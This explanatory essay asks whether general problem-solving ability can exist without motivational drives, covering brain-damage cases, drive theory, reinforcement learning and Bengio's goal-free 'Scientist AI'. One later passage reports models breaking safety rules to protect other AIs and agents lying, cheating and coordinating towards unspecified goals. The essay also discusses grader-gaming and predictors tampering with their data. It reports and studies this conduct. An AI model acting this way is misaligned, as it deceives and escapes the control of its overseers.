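# Can general problem-solving ability exist without intrinsic motivational drives?

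## What counts as problem-solving ability, a drive and wanting

Psychologists usually treat thinking and motivation as separate parts of the mind that work together. Thinking finds a way to reach an outcome, and motivation makes the outcome worth the effort. Whether a mind could think well with no motivation of its own is a question for psychology and neuroscience. It has recently become one for artificial intelligence (AI) research too, because people disagree about whether a highly capable machine would come to want things.

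Brain damage occasionally seems to reduce a person's motivation without impairing their thinking. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes deep in both halves of his brain. He still had a normal IQ, but he spent most of his day sitting at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He could solve problems an examiner gave him but set himself almost none. His case raises the question of whether a mind could be good at many kinds of problem with no drives at all.

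Some writers hold that ability and drive are separate, so a mind of any ability could have any drives or none. Others hold that ability develops only from drive. A third group holds that wanting comes with ability, because anything that can reach hard goals in an unpredictable world already behaves as if it wanted them. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their defenders often mean different things by "ability", "drive" and "want".

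Problem-solving ability is the capacity to reach specified outcomes across many unfamiliar kinds of task. A thermostat and a chess program lack it because each handles only one kind of task, even though the chess program can beat every human. A rat has some of this ability, and a person has much more. The ability is hard to measure because its owner may not use it. Researchers can observe only performance, and someone may leave an answer sheet blank because they could not do the task or because they did not care to. KD's normal scores are therefore informative, whereas low scores from an equally apathetic patient would have been hard to interpret.

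### Four things that go by the name of motivation

A drive, in the broad sense, is an internal state that, without instruction, makes some outcomes worth pursuing and energises the pursuit. In *Unconscious will as a neurobehavioral mechanism against adversity*, Anselme distinguishes two similar functions of motivation, which directs behaviour towards rewards and the cues that predict them and also gives that behaviour vigour. Theories of motivation have differed over which function matters more and over what produces them.

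The oldest precise theory starts from bodily need. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, treated drive as a quantity that depends on hours without food. It climbs roughly in a straight line for the first three hours, reaches its maximum at about 59 hours and then declines as starvation weakens the animal. Learning happens when a response comes close in time to a drop in the need, which strengthens the tendency of the same stimulus to evoke the same response. For the strength of the tendency to act, Hull wrote a product:

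E = D × V × K × J × H

Here D is drive, V reflects the intensity of the stimulus, K is an incentive term that grows with the weight of the food, J shrinks as the delay before the reward grows, and H is habit strength, which rises towards 1 as reinforced trials accumulate. Because the terms are multiplied together, an animal with no drive does nothing, however strong its habits. Hull therefore needed drive to explain both learning and action.

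Drive theory dominated the field for decades until experiments discredited it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews them. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese, although they had no deficit left to reduce. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would flow straight into the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. The most damaging result came from electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, which made rats eat, drink or mate, as a rise in drive should. The same rats worked to switch the current on, but if drive were unpleasant and reward were relief from it, the current should have been a punishment. Anselme adds the theoretical objection that a single general drive gives an animal energy but no indication of where to go, especially in a new place with no familiar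 cues. These findings refute Hull's mechanism, but not the broader idea that internal states make outcomes worth pursuing.

In Berridge's own account, hunger works mostly by making food, and signs of food, more attractive. This process is called incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks: a cue or reward becomes attractive and worth effort, apart from the pleasure of getting it. The pleasure reaction is called "liking", which experimenters measure in animals by facial and mouth movements, such as licking the lips after something sweet. One experiment that Berridge describes shows how "wanting" depends on the state of the body. Rats learned that a lever appearing through the wall meant a squirt of brine three times saltier than the sea, and they shrank from the lever. Drugs then depleted their bodies of sodium, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared,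 the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the brine again and found that they now liked it.

"Wanting" in this sense, also called incentive salience, differs from what Berridge calls cognitive wanting, which rests on memory and on expectations about what an action will bring and depends less on the brain's dopamine system. The two normally go together, with incentive salience adding urgency to a plan. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more cautious about separating wanting from liking, on the grounds that wanting normally works through reward value and that splits between the two often follow artificial or disease-related changes in dopamine. The difference between "wanting" and cognitive wanting matters more to whether problem-solving ability needs drives, because cues might lose their pull on a person who could still form an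 intention and carry it out.

Intrinsic motivation is a drive that the activity itself satisfies, without a separate reward, as with curiosity or the wish to master something. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, contrast it with extrinsic motivation, in which a person acts to gain a reward, avoid a punishment or secure some other result outside the activity. The psychologist Harry Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" around 1950 for rhesus monkeys that kept playing with mechanical puzzles unrewarded, and that played less spontaneously after he introduced rewards. Di Domenico and Ryan explain that such behaviour was a problem for Hull's followers, who tried adding an exploratory drive to their list of drives. But exploring does not resemble consuming, and animals often act to raise their curiosity, whereas an animal trying to reduce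 its drives should act to lower it. In 1959, Robert White proposed instead that having an effect on the world is satisfying in itself and that animals pursue it when no stronger need occupies them.

In the behaviourist sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) explains in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably begin to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and found a power socket. Wanting in this sense doesn't depend on what the blender feels or how its insides work.

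Four familiar cases show how far apart these definitions lie.

| | Bodily need | Incentive salience | Intrinsic motivation | Behaviourist wanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, though it corrects a deviation | No | No | Barely |
| Hungry rat | Yes | Yes, for food and its cues | Sometimes, when it explores | Yes, within a rat's reach |
| Chess program | No | No | No | Strongly on the board, nowhere else |
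| Person working to order | Not for the task itself | Possibly, for pay or praise | Only if the work is absorbing | Yes, while the order stands |

The thermostat partly fits Hull's picture, since it has a set point and acts until the deviation is gone. But success does not make any of its responses more likely, and a cold room does not lead it to try something else. It can heat a room from many starting temperatures but never closes an open window, so it has behaviourist wanting only to a very small degree. Soares treats such wanting as a matter of degree throughout. In his chess example, a program that wins however its opponent moves counts as steering the board towards checkmate, but the same program does nothing if its opponent leaves.

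A translator with no interest in manuals may translate a dull one because a client asked for it, and still look up the hard terms, work around a missing page and deliver on time. The goal came from the client, but the translator had some reason to take it on, perhaps money or a wish to be helpful. Work done on request is therefore poor evidence of work without drive. The same doubt applies to KD, because something led him to answer the examiner's questions. It may have been a remnant of ordinary motivation, or a habit of responding when spoken to that can hardly be called motivation.

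### The objection that motivation names no single cause

Murayama and Jach, in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, would regard that last uncertainty as typical of the field. They complain that psychologists observe people exploring and persisting, attribute this to a "need for competence", and treat that need as a black box. It predicts behaviour fairly well, but nobody has said what it is or how it produces behaviour, so nobody can settle whether it is the same thing as interest, self-efficacy or intrinsic motivation itself.

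They offer a model of information-seeking to show what processes might underlie an apparent need for mastery. An agent detects a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding and raises the value of similar information in future. The new knowledge also exposes further gaps, so the cycle continues. From outside, the agent appears to crave mastery, but no part of the model represents that need.

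Engineers have built agents along comparable lines. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, match White's idea to a system named RIDE, which pays an agent for each step according to

R = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

where φ(s) and φ(s′) are learned summaries of the situation before and after the step, and N(s′) counts visits to the new situation. The summaries keep only features that the agent's actions can affect. The agent therefore earns most by causing large changes that take it somewhere it has seldom been. An observer would probably call it curious, and the formula gives a complete account of what it receives reward for.

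Murayama and Jach acknowledge limits to their critique. The problem is less serious for hunger and sex than for a need for competence, because hunger and sex explain a narrower range of behaviour. A mechanistic model also doesn't eliminate motivation entirely. Theirs assumes that the agent seeks information with a high reward value, and they accept that this could be called a motive. That motive can be broken down further, into a response to novelty or uncertainty, but at some point the word "motive" stops being useful. Few researchers, for example, would posit a motive to explain why the eyes turn towards something that suddenly appears.

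This concession bears on whether ability can exist without drives. Any system that behaves needs something to trigger its behaviour. If every such trigger counts as a drive, then every problem-solver has one, and we learn nothing about KD or about machines. The question is substantive only if "drive" means something narrower, such as a lasting state that favours certain outcomes when nobody has asked for them.

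### Where goals come from, and when a drive is needed

An assigned goal comes from an instruction, a prompt or an experimenter. A self-set goal is one that a system adopts when nobody has given it a goal. KD did well on assigned goals and poorly on self-set ones. After losing his job, for example, he did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. The distinction can be less clear in machines. Lintunen and colleagues describe an agent, RIG, that draws target situations from its own compressed model of what it has seen and scores itself on how near it gets. People wrote the procedure that draws the targets, but they don't choose the targets themselves. Another of their examples, DIAYN, chooses uniformly at random which skill to practise, so a system can evidently have goals that nobody assigned without preferring any of them.

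Acquiring an ability through learning is also distinct from exercising it afterwards, and drive might be indispensable for one and irrelevant to the other. In Hull's equation, a well-trained rat that has just eaten keeps its habit strength H while its drive D is low, so it knows the maze but has little tendency to run it. Much animal research concerns acquisition, particularly instrumental learning, in which an animal learns which of its own actions brings a reward.

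The two distinctions divide "ability needs drive" into several claims that require different evidence. KD's IQ score measures how well he could use abilities he already had to pursue goals set by others. It cannot show how he would have fared at school without drives, or whether he could have planned a career. A language model's answer to an examination question is similarly limited as evidence, because the question supplies the goal and the model has already finished learning. If animals in an experiment fail to learn where food is, the result is evidence about learning, but it does not show whether they could have used the knowledge had they gained it earlier. Animal experiments are also harder to interpret because an experimenter cannot tell a rat what to do and has to make the outcome attractive to it, often by keeping it hungry. The result therefore depends partly on how much the rat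 wants the outcome, as well as on what it can do.

### What dissociations can and cannot establish

Much of the evidence from brain damage consists of dissociations, cases in which a patient loses one capacity and keeps another. A patient who loses drive but can still reason shows a single dissociation, which suggests that the two capacities rely on different machinery. But both might instead draw on the same resource, with starting things unprompted needing more of it than answering test questions does. Moderate damage would then abolish initiative and spare the test scores. A patient with the reverse pattern, strong drive and ruined reasoning, would make the dissociation double and rule out this explanation, because initiative cannot need both more and less of the resource than reasoning does.

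*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that patients with loss of self-activation, who stop starting things for themselves, have often had impaired planning and control as well, though some show no cognitive deficit. The frequent overlap might mean that reasoning depends on drive, but it might equally mean that the relevant circuits lie close enough together for one stroke to damage both. The rarer patients with no cognitive deficit are better evidence that the functions can separate, provided that the tests were demanding enough to detect a loss.

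Even a perfect double dissociation in adults reveals little about whether problem-solving ability could have developed without drive. KD had roughly four decades of ordinary curiosity, ambition and appetite before his strokes, and he had already learned whatever those drives had helped him to learn. Similarly, an adult who goes deaf usually continues to speak, but this doesn't show that hearing plays no part in learning speech, since a child born deaf rarely learns to speak without special help. KD's loss of drive was also incomplete. The strokes spared part of the structure they damaged, and he may have kept enough drive to cooperate with a test.

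### Dopamine and the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia are structures beneath the cortex that include the caudate, the putamen and the globus pallidus, where KD's strokes occurred. They form circuits with the frontal lobes that help to select and start actions. Damage on both sides can cause auto-activation deficit, a syndrome in which self-started thought and action diminish but outside prompting can restore them. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release into these structures and the frontal cortex, affects how much effort a reward seems to be worth. Drugs that suppress dopamine in people reduce how much they want a reward but not how much they like it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how this finding helped to overturn the view, held by most researchers for years, that dopamine is the brain's pleasure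 signal. Dopamine cells also respond to cues that predict rewards, often more strongly than to the rewards themselves, and many neuroscientists think that these responses help the brain to learn. An experiment that removes dopamine can therefore disrupt both learning an ability and having the energy to use it.

### Training rewards and motives

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. Training begins with the prediction of text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the fragment which did come next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing. They then usually apply reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and a person, another model or an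 automatic check, such as a test that runs the model's code, scores each attempt. The score is the reward. In its simplest form the adjustment is

Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇ log π(a)

where θ stands for the weights, R is the reward, b is a typical reward for comparison, and π(a) is the probability that the network gave to what it did. Attempts that score above b become more likely, and attempts that score below it less likely.

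In this formula, R only multiplies the size of the change. The network does not have to receive R as an input, represent it, or choose actions to get more of it. Scoring can stop when training ends, and the model works as before. Reward here resembles reinforcement in Hull's theory, where a drop in hunger strengthens whatever a rat has just done, whether or not the rat expected the drop. Incentive salience differs because it acts at the moment of choice and makes a particular object attractive.

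The shared vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Lintunen and colleagues point out that much work in reinforcement learning assumes the "reward hypothesis", on which goals and purposes amount to maximising expected total reward. That is a convenient way to specify what an agent should learn, but it does not establish what a trained network pursues. A network could learn to write working code because such code scored well, with nothing inside it that concerns scores. Another could learn to model the grader and aim for a high mark, since that too would raise its reward. Telling them apart takes evidence about how they behave when doing the task well would not earn the highest mark, or about what their weights compute.

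## The case that intelligence and drives are separate

The philosopher David Hume made the classic argument that thought is separate from motivation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). On his account, people use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to trace causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, and he would not care about the total otherwise. People who know that fire burns keep their hands out of it only because they dislike pain. Hume concluded that reason alone can never be a motive for action and that it serves the passions.

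Philosophers now usually put the point in terms of beliefs and desires. A belief is at fault if it doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire is satisfied by changing the world. In Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration from 1957, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. On this view, two people can agree on every fact and want opposite things, and one person can stop wanting something without learning anything new.

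Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree. They hold that someone who recognises a duty to keep a promise can act on that recognition alone, without already wanting to keep promises. If they are right, a good enough reasoner would acquire some motives just by reasoning. Humeans reply that people in deep depression often still believe they ought to get up or phone a friend, but feel no motivation to do either.

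### Any goal, or no goal

Hume's argument supports the claim that a mind's reasoning ability does not determine what it wants. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a version of this claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A stronger claim is that a mind could reason well with no goals at all. *The selfish machine*, an essay about AI and natural selection, makes both claims in one sentence, saying that two equally smart entities can have totally different aims, or none, in which case they might just sit there.

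The any-goal claim can be true even if the no-goal claim is false, because intelligence could be compatible with any goal and still require some goal. Hume's merchant does not support the no-goal claim, since he does his accounts only to pay his debts. If he had never cared about money or anything else, he might not have learned to add.

### Hawkins's two-part brain

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain research company Numenta, turned the Humean division into a claim about anatomy in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He starts from the difference between the neocortex and the older structures beneath it. The older brain has many specialised parts. Chace's *A new theory of intelligence* explains that the neocortex looks much the same throughout, an observation Hawkins took from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Hawkins infers that every region of the neocortex does the same basic job, which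 is to learn a model of the world.

Hawkins used this division in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, who thought that such complex machines must offer countless ways to stumble into grave danger. In *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, datadoodle paraphrases Hawkins as saying that the neocortex models things such as the feel of a coffee cup, the sound of a voice and the meaning of traffic signals, while the old brain produces the desires for safety, food, sex and sleep. Machines will have only the brain that people give them, he argues, and people have no reason to give them the old one. He compares a model of the world to a map, which can show the way to many places but has no desire to go to any of them. He therefore accepts that AI carries risks but denies that it threatens human existence.

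The map comparison is persuasive about knowledge but less so about problem-solving, because someone using a map still has to choose a destination, compare routes and notice when a road is closed. Hawkins accepts this. In his book, he includes goals and motivations among the things an intelligent machine will need, and he expects its designers to supply them. He is therefore defending the any-goal claim and adding that ambition and fear will not arise by accident.

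His anatomical account also leaves open whether the neocortex could learn on its own. It may be a distinct sheet of tissue, but in a living animal it learns while older structures keep the animal awake, turn its eyes and make some events matter more than others. According to several brain-based theories of learning, the neocortex could not learn much without them.

### Evolution as the source of ambition

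The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019) reach a similar conclusion from evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article for Scientific American. They argue that intelligence does not itself create a drive for power. People expect clever machines to seek power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others and reproduce. Intelligence served that drive as horns do, but horns do not make an animal want to fight. Natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

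Zador and LeCun support the argument with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, but competing males sometimes do. Zador and LeCun suggest that this behaviour is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Comparing the sexes is useful because males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence. However, the comparison separates intelligence only from the drive for dominance, since a female elephant that never fights for rank still looks for food and protects her calf.

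Their definition of intelligence also limits what the argument can establish. They define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and say that intelligence does not supply the goal. On that definition, a mind without any goal would have nothing to apply its intelligence to. LeCun's later paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) fits this reading. It proposes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest expected cost. A module that learning cannot alter would compute the basic part of the cost, much as pain and hunger do in animals. LeCun suggested that designers could also use this module to make new situations attractive, so that the machine would explore. Such a machine would have drives, though not an urge to dominate unless somebody built one in.

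The premise that AI has not gone through natural selection might not stay true. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry responds to them in *What Does AI Want?*, and his answer to that question is "nothing much".

A more immediate difficulty is that machines could acquire evolved drives without evolving, because language models learn from text written by people shaped by evolution. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour that does not serve the user's goal, such as "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discussed a run of recent incidents, including some in which AI agents had coordinated towards goals that nobody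 had specified. Such incidents count against Zador and LeCun's assurance that intelligence will serve whatever goals we set. They do not refute the claim that intelligence and drives are separable, since the drives might have come from the training text or the training rewards rather than from intelligence itself.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that intelligence can be separated from drives and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any goals. They argue that current training methods instil goals by having models imitate people and by rewarding them for results.

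The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. An ordinary image classifier, trained to give the observed labels the highest possible probability, has no such preference because the evidence determines its answers. It would have one if its designers artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. The Scientist AI is supposed to resemble the ordinary classifier, but with far wider knowledge.

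It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories T to explain the data D and weight each of them by how well it fits and how briefly it can be stated:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. An inference machine, which is a neural network, would then estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

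P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Neither formula has a term for how welcome an answer would be. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that goals could still arise. A system trying to maximise its long-run accuracy might make the world more predictable. A published forecast can also change what it predicts, as when a poll affects an election. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, and a system that picked among them would be influencing events. Their main remedy is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, for instance because somebody deleted it unread.

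*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out these requirements formally. It proposes converting most training text into records of who claimed what. The system would then treat a person's stated wish to survive as a fact about that person, to be explained, and would have no reason to continue the text by expressing the same wish. The paper also requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers.

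One of their examples shows how this second requirement restricts goals. A number z moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects the odds. The situation is symmetrical, so a predictor that satisfies the requirement must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. If b(z) is the amount by which its forecast of an upward step exceeds one half, then

b(−z) = −b(z)

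To steer the number towards 5, a predictor would have to lean upwards at both 3 and −3. That would make b positive at both positions, which would violate the equation. But a predictor that steered towards 0 would satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

They also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect both numbers to be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes and nothing in training would reward the coordination. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice, so engineers would still need to show that the limit is low.

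Scientist AI is a detailed argument that high ability without goals is possible, but it is not yet a working example. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, which will first be used to check the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones. The 2026 paper specifies what converting the training text must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for doing it.

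### The premises and the weakest of them

Put together, these arguments give the following case for the no-goal claim:

1. Knowing what is true, including what an action would lead to, does not by itself make any outcome worth pursuing.
2. Problem-solving ability consists of learning a model of the world and working out answers from it.
3. The drives of humans and other animals come from a different source, namely older brain structures that natural selection shaped.
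4. Engineers can build the model without that source and can keep training from putting drives back in.
5. A system can learn such a model and answer questions from it without anything choosing what to learn or think about.

The no-goal claim depends on the fifth premise, which is the weakest of the five. The any-goal claim does not, since a mind that needed some goal in order to learn could still have almost any goal. The world contains far more data than any system can take in, and any body of data supports more inferences than a system has time to draw, so something has to select among them.

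People choose the data for a system that learns from a fixed collection, and much of what is available exists because other people were curious, ambitious or paid to find it out. The system therefore benefits from human drives, though it may need none of its own.

A scientific system eventually has to go beyond its collection, and Bengio and colleagues describe how theirs could propose experiments. It would score each possible experiment e by how much the result should reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right:

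gain(e) = H(T) − E[H(T | result of e)]

H measures uncertainty, and E is an average over the possible results. To train the part that proposes experiments, the system would repeatedly pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory from its world model and simulate the result the theory predicts. One network would learn from these simulations to estimate the gain, and another would learn to propose experiments with higher estimated gain more often. Humans would then run or simulate the chosen experiments.

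From outside, this would look a lot like curiosity. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information, and propose excluding tampering from the options it considers. This precaution makes sense only if selecting for information can go wrong the way pursuing a goal can. Unlike a curious animal, however, the procedure ranks experiments when somebody asks for one and does nothing to get them done. If engineers left it running all day and connected it to laboratory equipment, it would be harder to deny that the system had a drive.

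Thinking requires selection too, even when no new data come in. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to a nearly blind person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The altimeter gives the height of the current spot, which stands for the quality of one theory, but it does not show where to walk next, and there are too many spots to visit them all. The researchers suggest starting the system with all the theories that human scientists have proposed. This ensures that it overlooks none of those, but does not guarantee that it will find better ones.

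Their example of the board game Go also bears on the fifth premise. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, and they use this contrast to show that a model of a world can be much simpler than the ability to answer questions about it. AlphaGo surpassed human players by learning from games it generated itself, but both sides in those games were playing to win. Games of random legal moves would have followed the same rules and taught the network very little about strong play. Playing to win led the program to the tiny fraction of possible games worth studying.

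The fifth premise is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version may be true: a system can learn and reason without preferring any outcome in the outside world, as long as some rule directs its attention. The rule might be to look for whatever would make the answer to its current question more accurate. A system could use this rule to rank lines of thought without caring what happens after it answers. Whether the rule counts as a drive is partly a matter of definition, but it does not amount to hunger, fear or ambition.

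Under the modest version, someone else still has to decide which questions are worth asking. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments, gather information and ask its own questions, all of which seem to require agency. They reply that people, or a separate program with explicit rules that humans can inspect, could make those choices while the predictor stayed disinterested. This may well be safer, but it keeps the predictor free of goals by giving them to another part of the system.

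## The case that intelligence depends on drives

Many psychologists and AI researchers think that solving any hard problem requires drives to value outcomes, direct attention and determine when to stop. Someone looking for a flat, for example, has to judge whether one flat is better than another, choose which of several hundred advertisements to read, and at some point stop looking and sign a lease. Facts about rents and train times help but do not settle these questions. On this view, a mind without drives might know a great deal but would solve very little, and Bengio's predictor would be useful only as part of a larger system that had goals.

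Researchers have given different arguments that intelligence depends on drives. The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his on how people make choices, and several theorists of the brain base theirs on how the brain learns. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, bases his on what intelligence is.

### Feelings that end deliberation

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio asked what it would be like to decide by calculation alone. Someone choosing a flat this way would list the options, estimate how likely and how good each one's consequences are, and compare the totals. Ten flats with five consequences each, and five further consequences of each of those, already give 250 outcomes to assess. Nobody can hold that many in mind, or work out from the facts alone how far ahead to look. The outcomes also differ in kind, so the person needs some way to weigh a shorter journey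 to work against a noisier street.

Damasio proposed that feelings narrow a person's options before careful reasoning begins, leaving few enough for reasoning to finish. When something turns out badly, the brain links that kind of outcome to the bodily state that accompanied it, such as a tightening stomach. When the person later imagines a similar outcome, the bodily state returns, or the brain simulates it, and the person drops the option without analysing it further. A pleasant feeling instead draws attention to an option. Damasio called these feelings somatic markers. He developed the theory partly from a patient who still did well on intelligence tests after frontal-lobe damage but made disastrous decisions.

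OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a similar case in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which a man lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, the part of some reinforcement learning systems that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. Without one, a model may take many thousands of steps on a problem and learn nothing until somebody grades its solution. A value function lets a chess player who loses a piece tell at once that the last few moves were bad, and lets a mathematician who gives up on an approach learn not to start that way again.

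The usual method for learning a value function is temporal difference learning, which Sutton pioneered. It compares successive predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward predicted from the current situation, V(s′) is the prediction one step later, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton applied the idea to founding a company, which might pay off only after ten years. Suppose a founder estimates the chance of success at 10% and raises the estimate to 15% after signing a large customer. If success counts as a reward of 1 and γ is 1, δ is 0.05. Because δ is positive, it reinforces the actions that won the customer, years before the founder makes any money.

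Sutskever conceded that anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, only more slowly. A value function is therefore an aid to efficiency, but an important one, since a person who needs hours to choose socks has a serious problem even if he eventually chooses well. The medical case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the damage may have left some emotion intact and may have harmed the man's thinking directly, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* points out.

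It is unclear whether Damasio's argument requires feelings or only a quick way of valuing options. The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri thinks the conscious feeling of being motivated may accompany action without causing it. Suri's example, in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A hungry worm is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, but it is hard to believe that it feels anything like a person's motivation.

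A simple rule can also end a search. If the flat-hunter must accept or refuse each flat on the spot, the best policy is to view roughly the first 37% without taking any, then take the first that beats them all. With a long list, this finds the best flat about 37% of the time. The rule requires a way to rank flats, which an instruction could supply, such as "the cheapest within half an hour of the office". An assigned goal and a stopping rule can therefore fill the role Damasio gave to feelings, at least when the instruction covers everything that matters.

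Most instructions leave out some of what matters. A request to find a flat may not mention damp walls or a landlord with a bad reputation, but most people would take both into account. A person acting for a friend can fill such gaps by imagining living in the flat. A language model might fill them from what it has learned about people's preferences. Sutskever thought that a model could pick up something like a human value function from its training text, but he was not sure. If it can, it would need information about what people dislike about damp walls, but it would not need to dislike them itself.

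### Rewards that select thoughts

A brain also has to learn which thoughts are worth having. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks motivation governs this selection as well as the choice of actions. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), he says we think only what we are motivated to think, though he admits that this is at some level an empty tautology. His account of how the brain settles on a goal is more specific. One region of the frontal cortex tracks outcomes that matter biologically, such as food or company. Another holds a plan for reaching the outcome, and a third weighs the outcome against the effort. These regions influence one another until they converge on a proposal. The basal ganglia then approve or reject it, depending on what they have learned through dopamine about earlier proposals. If they reject it, the cortex forms another plan and the process repeats.

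O'Reilly and his colleagues simulated this process with a virtual rat called Emery, which forages in a cross-shaped maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places. On each run, Emery lacks two things, perhaps water and the vitamins in vegetables. Any of the foods may also have a drawback, such as rotten meat or bitter vegetables. Emery selects one target based on its needs and what it has learned about each place, and keeps that goal as it approaches. Its changing needs explain why it goes to different places on different runs, even with the same knowledge.

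According to O'Reilly, people also value a goal differently once they have started on it. For example, they may put off a tax return, then find it less unpleasant than they expected and dislike leaving it unfinished. Because a goal is hard to abandon, the brain is cautious about choosing one. Satisfaction, frustration and boredom help it finish goals, drop them and look for new ones. O'Reilly thinks computer models of human motivation will probably need built-in drives that do the same. He leaves open how the brain recognises that it has reached a goal. When the goal is to eat, this might happen at the first sight of food, the first taste or the end of the meal.

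Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a broader theory of how drives train the brain. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In his scheme, the learning subsystem learns from experience during an animal's life, includes the cortex, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of it. It sends out reward signals, which Byrnes regards as the source of all motivation. On this theory, similar learning machinery can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who seeks status because their brains reward different things.

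On Byrnes's account, the rewards apply to thoughts too. The cortex produces a thought, such as going to the gym, and other circuits predict what it will lead to, including effort, pain or food. The steering subsystem has no concept of a gym, so it uses these predictions to rate the thought as good or bad overall. A good thought persists and can guide action. If the thought is bad, another replaces it, perhaps going to a café. Over many episodes, the cortex learns to produce thoughts that the steering subsystem rates as good.

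Unlike Hawkins, who divides the brain in a similar way, Byrnes does not find this division reassuring. He objects that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own, so the danger depends on what engineers attach to it. He does not think they need to copy every human drive. Some people with almost no sympathy or guilt plan and reason very well, which suggests to him that social instincts are not necessary for general intelligence. His candidates for necessary drives are curiosity and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to people and speech, since curiosity alone might lead a machine to study ever finer patterns in clouds and ignore everything else.

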